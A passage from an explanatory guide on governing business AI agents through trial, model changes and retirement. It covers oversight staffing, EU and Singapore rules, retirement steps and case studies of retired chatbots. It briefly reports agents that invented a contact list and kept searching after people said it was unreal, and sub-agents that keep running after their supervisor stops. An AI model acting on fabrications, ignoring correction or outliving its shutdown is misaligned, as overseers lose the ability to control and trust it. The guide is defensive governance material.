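The comparison with probation is misleading about what happens after probation ends. An employee who passes still has reasons to behave well, including wages, reputation and the risk of dismissal, and the employer relies on these as well as on the employee's record. An agent has no career to lose, so the retailer has only its own controls and the agent's record to rely on. The retailer also can't hold an agent responsible for wrongly refusing a customer. Responsibility stays with people, and it should rest with those who can change what the agent does. A reviewer who can't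 pause an agent shouldn't be named as responsible for it, because she would be blamed for errors she had no power to stop.

An engineer can also replace an agent's model overnight without changing its name, account or dashboard entry. A manager who thinks of the agent as a colleague may expect it to stay the same, as an employee would, and not notice that its probation should start again.

The largest difference between an agent and human reviewers is that all copies of the agent share the same misunderstandings. If the agent misunderstands the return period, every copy makes the same mistake in every case, whereas the same misunderstanding by one of four human reviewers affects about a quarter of the cases, and a colleague may notice the discrepancy. A second person checking the first adds some independent judgment, but a second copy of the agent adds much less.

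Because identical agents share the same faults, the retailer can review their records together. If it runs them in five countries under the same warranty rules, and each handles 20 claims a week, it can collect 300 cases in three weeks instead of 15. An engineer can also test an agent on 500 old cases overnight, repeat the test five times and restore last month's version if it does badly, none of which is possible with an employee. The retailer should therefore test agents much more thoroughly than it would test a person.

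### What the EU and Singapore ask at each stage

The EU AI Act applies its main oversight duties to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. An ordinary refunds agent probably isn't high-risk, but a retailer that also used an agent to shortlist applicants would have to meet those duties. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which IMDA updated in May 2026, is voluntary and covers agents generally.

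| Stage | EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Design and trial | Article 14: the provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it | Limit the agent's tools and access, choose which actions need approval, and test it before release |
| Operation | Article 26: the organisation using it must assign competent, trained people with the authority to oversee it, monitor it, and suspend it if it appears to present a serious risk. Article 72: the provider must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life | Monitor the agent, and audit whether human oversight still works |
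| Change | A substantial modification requires a new assessment of whether the system complies | Check that the agent still works as expected despite model drift or changes around it |

The EU duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys. An agent deployed now could still be in use when the duties apply.

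Singapore's advice is more specific about when a human should approve an action. It recommends approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions, and also when the agent behaves unusually or reaches a limit the user has set. Neither text sets a number of error-free cases after which an organisation may loosen oversight. That is reasonable, because the number depends on how much harm an error does, but it means each organisation has to set and defend its own standard.

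The EU rules also divide oversight between the supplier of an AI system and the organisation that uses it. If a supplier changes the model behind a hiring agent, the supplier knows what changed, while the employer sees the effect on applicants. Article 26 requires the employer to report risks, and Article 72 requires the supplier to study how the system performs in use. A retailer could ask for similar terms in its contract for the refunds agent, including notice before each model update.

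### Dividing the review hours

The retailer's four reviewers have 120 hours a week between them at every stage, but they should use those hours differently as the agent's role changes. In the trial, the agent decides only 1,000 cases a week and existing customer service staff handle the rest. During a model change, the old model keeps 8,000 cases and 2,000 go to the new model, whose refund limit is lower, at $150.

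| Hours a week | Trial | Steady operation | Model change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving the agent's decisions | 50 | 15 | 17 |
| Deciding escalated cases | 17 | 67 | 67 |
| Sampling finished work | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| Deciding cases without seeing the agent's answer | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Corrections, access and role reviews | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Spare time for busy periods | 15 | 10 | 8 |
| Total | 120 | 120 | 120 |

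In the trial, reviewers approve every decision, and a second person rechecks 300 of them. The reviewers also decide 150 cases without seeing the agent's answer, which gives the retailer a baseline for judging the agent later.

In steady operation, only the 300 refunds above $200 still need approval, and escalated cases take more than half the week. Leaving ten hours free keeps the average wait for an escalated case at about 25 minutes.

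During the model change, reviewers sample 400 of the new model's cases and only 100 of the old model's. This weakens the check on the old model for a few weeks, which is acceptable because that model has a long record and has not changed. Reviewers also stop deciding cases without the agent's help. They should resume once the change is complete, because a retailer that changes models every two months could otherwise go without the practice for much of the year.

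This plan works only while the old model is available. If the supplier had already withdrawn it, the new model would have to handle all 10,000 cases. Approvals at the $150 limit would take 25 hours and escalated cases would take 67 hours, leaving 28 hours for everything else. Reading 500 finished cases would take another 25 hours, and the remaining three wouldn't be enough for a busy Monday, let alone a fault in the new model. The owner can avoid this by starting the change as soon as the supplier announces the withdrawal date.

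## Retiring an agent and its role

An owner can test, narrow and widen an agent's role for years, but eventually the retailer will want to end it. Retirement is the planned ending of an agent's role. It is complete when the agent has no access, no running processes and no open work. Several smaller steps resemble it:

| Step | What ends | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing the agent | New decisions, for now | The role, the access and the open cases |
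| Replacing its model | The old model's decisions | The role, the account and usually the permissions |
| Moving the role to another agent | The old agent's supply of cases | The job itself, and the old agent's access until somebody removes it |
| Deleting one running copy | That copy | Every other copy, and the account they share |
| Retirement | The agent's role, access, processes and open work | Records that the retailer has to keep |

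In IBM's *What is agent lifecycle management?*, McGrath and Downie (2026) explain that managing a model is only part of managing an agent. The agent also includes prompts, memory, tools and permissions, all of which can outlast the model.

### An agent that nobody uses

Suppose the retailer built a second agent to issue vouchers for a spring promotion. The promotion ended in May, and the agent hasn't handled a case since. In December its API token still works, so the agent is idle but not retired, even though everyone who remembers it would say it was gone. Anyone who stole the token could issue vouchers, and the theft might go unnoticed for longer than it would with the refunds agent, because nobody reads this agent's output any more.

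Cutting off an agent's access isn't enough either. If the IT department cancels the refunds agent's token while 100 customers are waiting for a decision, the agent can do no more harm, but those customers still have no answer. A policy that disables inactive agents would deal with the voucher agent's token, but it would leave the customer details in the agent's memory, and an administrator could switch the agent back on.

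### Grounds for retirement

The retailer should retire the voucher agent because its purpose no longer exists. It should also retire any agent without an owner, even one that works well, because nobody has the authority to act when that agent stops working well. The retailer could allow two weeks to find a new owner and begin retirement if nobody accepts.

Whether an agent's work is poor enough to justify retiring it depends on the alternative. People who take six minutes a case at $30 an hour would cost $30,000 a week to decide 10,000 refunds. If they got 1 per cent wrong, and each mistake cost about $102, as in the earlier example of high- and low-value cases, the total would be about $40,200. The agent costs $6,600 a week before its mistakes, so it stays cheaper than people until about 3.3 per cent of its decisions are wrong. The owner might well retire it sooner, since this calculation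 leaves out the customers who stop shopping there. A better agent is also a reason for retirement, but the owner should count the cost of testing the replacement and moving the work to it.

Overseeing an agent can also cost more than having a person do the work, especially in small roles. A person could decide the retailer's 20 weekly warranty claims in ten minutes each, for a total of $100 a week. With the agent's recommendation, a reviewer needs only three minutes per claim, which brings the total to $30. But suppose testing new models on warranty claims and reviewing that part of the role takes three hours a week, or $90. The agent then costs $20 a week more than it saves, even before model fees. It would need about 26 claims a week to break even, because the tests take the same time however many claims arrive.

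### Why organisations are slow to act

Retiring an agent, like removing a permission, brings no visible benefit and might break something. The people who know the agent best are often those who proposed it, and retiring it may look like admitting failure.

Many organisations also have no formal process for retiring agents. In a survey that the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) published in April, only 21 per cent of respondents had one, and 82 per cent had agents in their systems that they hadn't known about and so couldn't have retired. The survey covered 418 IT and security professionals, according to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*. Token Security, which sells identity security for agents and benefits from alarming answers, commissioned it.

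New York City kept a chatbot running for nearly two years after journalists found that it gave illegal advice. The city had launched it in autumn 2023 to explain city rules to business owners. When journalists tested it in 2024, it said, for example, that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The mayor, Eric Adams, promised to fix it, and officials added disclaimers and improved some answers. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down and was sending visitors to its main website. The immediate reason was a search for savings by people who hadn't launched the chatbot.

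Starbucks acted faster, ending an inventory app in May 2026 that it had given its North American cafés in September 2025. The app counted milk and syrups with a tablet's camera and laser scanner, and workers had complained of frequent miscounts before it ended (Cunningham, 2026, for Reuters). One shift supervisor told Rogelberg (2026), in *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment*, that the app "got less accurate over time" and that cafés had to rearrange their storerooms for it. Starbucks said it wanted one standard way of counting, and had earlier said the app improved the availability of products. Staff went back to counting milk and syrups by hand, as they had continued to do for other goods.

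### Expiry dates

An expiry date means that an agent is retired unless someone gives a reason to keep it. The retailer could approve the refunds agent for one year, after which the role ends unless the owner renews it in writing. She would have to state what the agent is still for, what it costs including oversight, who will own it next year and what the retailer would do without it.

If owners renew out of habit and let only half of the useless agents lapse at each yearly date, a useless agent lasts an average of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 years, by the formula for excess permissions. Six-month terms would halve that. A sensible compromise is to give experiments 30-day terms and established agents one-year terms.

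American states have tried the same idea on public agencies. In 1976, Colorado passed the first general "sunset" law, which closes certain agencies unless the legislature renews them. Many states followed, but some later dropped their laws, partly because the reviews took so much work. A retailer with hundreds of small AI agents could have the same problem, so the renewal form for a small agent should take only a few minutes.

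A useful agent can also expire by accident, so the retailer should set the expiry date for a quiet month and warn both the owner and her manager 60 days ahead. On the expiry date, the harness should stop giving the agent new cases but keep its credentials working until somebody has dealt with the open cases.

### The steps in order

Retirement begins with a plan. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 40* requires Australian government agencies to set out what they will shut down and why, what depends on it and how the service will continue, and to tell people in advance. For the refunds agent, the plan would list the website's refund form, the marketing agent and the finance team's dashboard, which all rely on it.

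| Step | For the refunds agent | What fails in another order |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop new cases | Send requests to people or to the replacement | If this comes later, a new case arrives every minute while staff try to empty the queue |
| 2. Settle or hand over open cases | Let the agent finish simple cases and give people the rest | If credentials go first, a customer may have an email promising a refund that the agent can no longer pay |
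| 3. Stop sub-agents and scheduled jobs | End its helpers and the nightly job that retries failed payments | If the main agent goes first, the only list of its helpers may go with it |
| 4. Revoke credentials | Cancel its tokens, open sessions and account | If this waits for the paperwork, a thief has longer to use a token that nobody is watching |
| 5. Remove dependencies | Redirect the form, the marketing agent and the dashboard | If the logs go first, nobody can look up which systems still call the agent |
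| 6. Keep or delete memory and logs | Archive the decision logs and delete the agent's notes | If this comes before the handover, reviewers lose the history of open cases |
| 7. Test that nothing still runs | Try the old token and send a test request | If credentials still work, silence shows only that the agent was idle |
| 8. Record who closed it | Enter the name, date, reason and test results | If somebody signs before the test, the record may be false |

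Published advice differs on when to revoke credentials. Okta's *AI agent lifecycle management* (2025) recommends revoking them as soon as an organisation retires or replaces an agent. This is right if somebody may have stolen the token, even if some cases are left unfinished. In a planned retirement, waiting a few days would avoid interrupting a payment in progress, which can leave staff unsure whether the customer has the money. The retailer could reduce the risk during those days by limiting the token to the open cases.

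Closed cases can also return. In the earlier example, customers or staff reopened 470 of each week's cases over the following 60 days. If the reopenings are spread evenly over that period, about 2,000 cases will reopen after the agent's last decision. At ten minutes each, they would take more than 330 hours, so the plan needs to specify who will handle them.

### Memory and logs

The retailer needs the log of an agent's decisions as evidence in bank disputes, and to look for other errors if somebody discovers a fault after the agent has gone. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 41* requires Australian agencies to keep compliance records, including those that the retirement itself produces. The EU AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep their automatic logs for at least six months. But EU data protection law allows an organisation to hold personal data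 only for as long as it needs the data. The retailer should therefore set a deletion date for the logs when it archives them and restrict who can read them until then.

Keeping the agent's memory is harder to justify. It may contain customers' details and mistaken rules, such as the note that refunds to other cards are acceptable. Copying all of it to the next agent could pass on those mistakes. Reid and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which one agent invented a list of 93 contacts and another created an empty file with the list's name. Other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed, and four of them spent four days searching for it while people told them it wasn't real. A replacement for the refunds agent should start from rules that the owner has approved, and the retailer should delete the rest of the old agent's memory unless a dispute or the law requires keeping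 it.

### Testing that nothing still runs

If the agent's old token fails, that is good evidence that the token was cancelled, but the agent may have had another. The engineer should search the payment system and the customer database for any activity under the agent's identity after the closing date. A job that runs on the last day of each month could go unnoticed for weeks, so the search should continue for at least a month, or for a quarter if the agent did any quarterly work. The security team can also set an alert for any attempt to use the cancelled token, because an attempt would reveal that a forgotten job is still running or that someone has stolen the token.

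### Sub-agents that outlive their supervisor

Some agents can start others. During a busy week, the refunds agent might launch sub-agents to compare photographs with product listings. If an engineer then terminates the refunds agent, its sub-agents may keep running, and nobody sees what they do because they reported only to the refunds agent. Reid and colleagues call these sub-agents orphaned instances and recommend three remedies.

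With recursive shutdown, an agent that receives a stop signal passes it to every sub-agent it started, and they pass it to theirs. This works in an orderly retirement, but if the refunds agent has crashed, it can't pass the signal on. The harness should therefore keep its own list of sub-agents and send them the signal itself.

A time limit on each sub-agent works without any stop signal. If the refunds agent starts 60 sub-agents an hour and each can run for at most 30 minutes, no more than about 30 are running when the refunds agent stops, and all of them have ended half an hour later. If sub-agents can start their own helpers, though, each helper would get a fresh 30 minutes and the chain might never end, so a sub-agent's deadline should never be later than its supervisor's.

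Caps on the number of sub-agents and on their spending limit the damage orphaned sub-agents can do, but don't prevent sub-agents from being orphaned. Revoking credentials helps only if it interrupts work already under way. Otherwise, if the payment system checks a sub-agent's permission only at the start of its task, the sub-agent could keep sending refunds after the retailer has cancelled its access.

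### Returning the work to people

If no other agent takes over, people have to decide the refunds. At six minutes each, 10,000 cases a week take 1,000 hours, or about 33 people working 30 hours each. The retailer has four reviewers, who stay in practice by deciding some cases without the agent, but the other 29 people would be new to the work.

The retailer could need fewer people if ordinary software with fixed rules decided the 8,000 simple returns. Staff would then spend 200 hours on the 2,000 disputed deliveries, which is work for about seven people. The retailer could also retire the agent in stages, taking away one kind of case at a time as it trained staff.

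A rehearsal would show whether this is realistic. On a quiet day, the harness could send 240 random requests to the reviewers without the agent's answers, which should fill their 24 working hours, while colleagues cover the approvals and escalations. A second person would check the decisions. If each case took nine minutes instead of six, the retailer would need 50 people rather than 33. The rehearsal might also reveal that two reviewers no longer have a login for the payment system, or that the only up-to-date copy of the refund rules is in the agent's instructions. The retailer should repeat the rehearsal with staff from outside the team, since those staff would do most of the work after a real retirement.

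The law may give companies another reason to keep trained people. From 1 January 2027, Californians can demand a human customer service agent within 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day, according to Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026), which quotes Ars Technica.

### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, told a union it would cut 90 roles. It planned to replace 45 of them with a voice bot on its customer enquiries line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, as Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure* reports. But staff saw calls rising, and the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones, according to the Finance Sector Union's *WIN*.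 The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal.

In August the bank reversed the cuts. It told Information Age that it had not adequately considered "all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant (*CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*). The 45 employees could stay, move to another job in the bank or leave with a payment. The bank reversed only the job cuts, though many accounts treat the decision as the end of the voice bot. The bot was still sorting incoming calls when the decision became public, according to Crozier (2025) in *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*.

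Both sides' figures could be true, because a bot can save 2,000 calls a week while the total still rises for other reasons. But even the bank's figure was a weak case for 45 redundancies. It equals about 44 calls a week per role, or nine per working day, which seems low for a call centre. According to the union, managers admitted that they hadn't properly considered that the rise in calls would last for months. A longer trial with the staff still in place would have shown that the rise was lasting before anyone lost a job.

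Before this dispute, the bank had begun to replace a different system, its older chatbot. It moved nearly 700 chatbot topics to Microsoft software and launched a new chatbot in late 2024, according to *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI* (Tarre, 2026). The chatbot is now part of a wider customer service platform, which passes customers to a specialist when it detects signs of vulnerability.

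### McDonald's drive-through ordering

McDonald's had tested automated ordering from IBM since 2021, in more than 100 restaurants according to The Washington Times (2024). In June 2024 it announced the end of the test and gave restaurants until 26 July to switch the system off. Customers had posted videos of the software misunderstanding them, including one in which it kept adding chicken nuggets while they asked it to stop, according to ABC News' *McDonald's is ending its test run of AI-powered drive-thrus with IBM*. These complaints probably prompted the decision, but McDonald's declined to discuss accuracy and, according to CFO Dive, did not explain how it had judged the system's performance.

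Staff took the orders again, which was fairly easy because the restaurants already employed people who knew how. Two years later, McDonald's began testing a Google-powered successor, ArchIQ, at five American restaurants, according to ABC News' *McDonald's testing new AI ordering technology at some drive-thrus* (2026). The tests were still running in October 2026 (Tech Times UK, *McDonald's Gives AI Another Shot*, 2026). A franchise owner said that ArchIQ had completed 90 per cent of orders without passing them to a person. That figure doesn't show how many of those orders were right. Staff still have to take one order in ten, so each restaurant needs somebody ready to take over.
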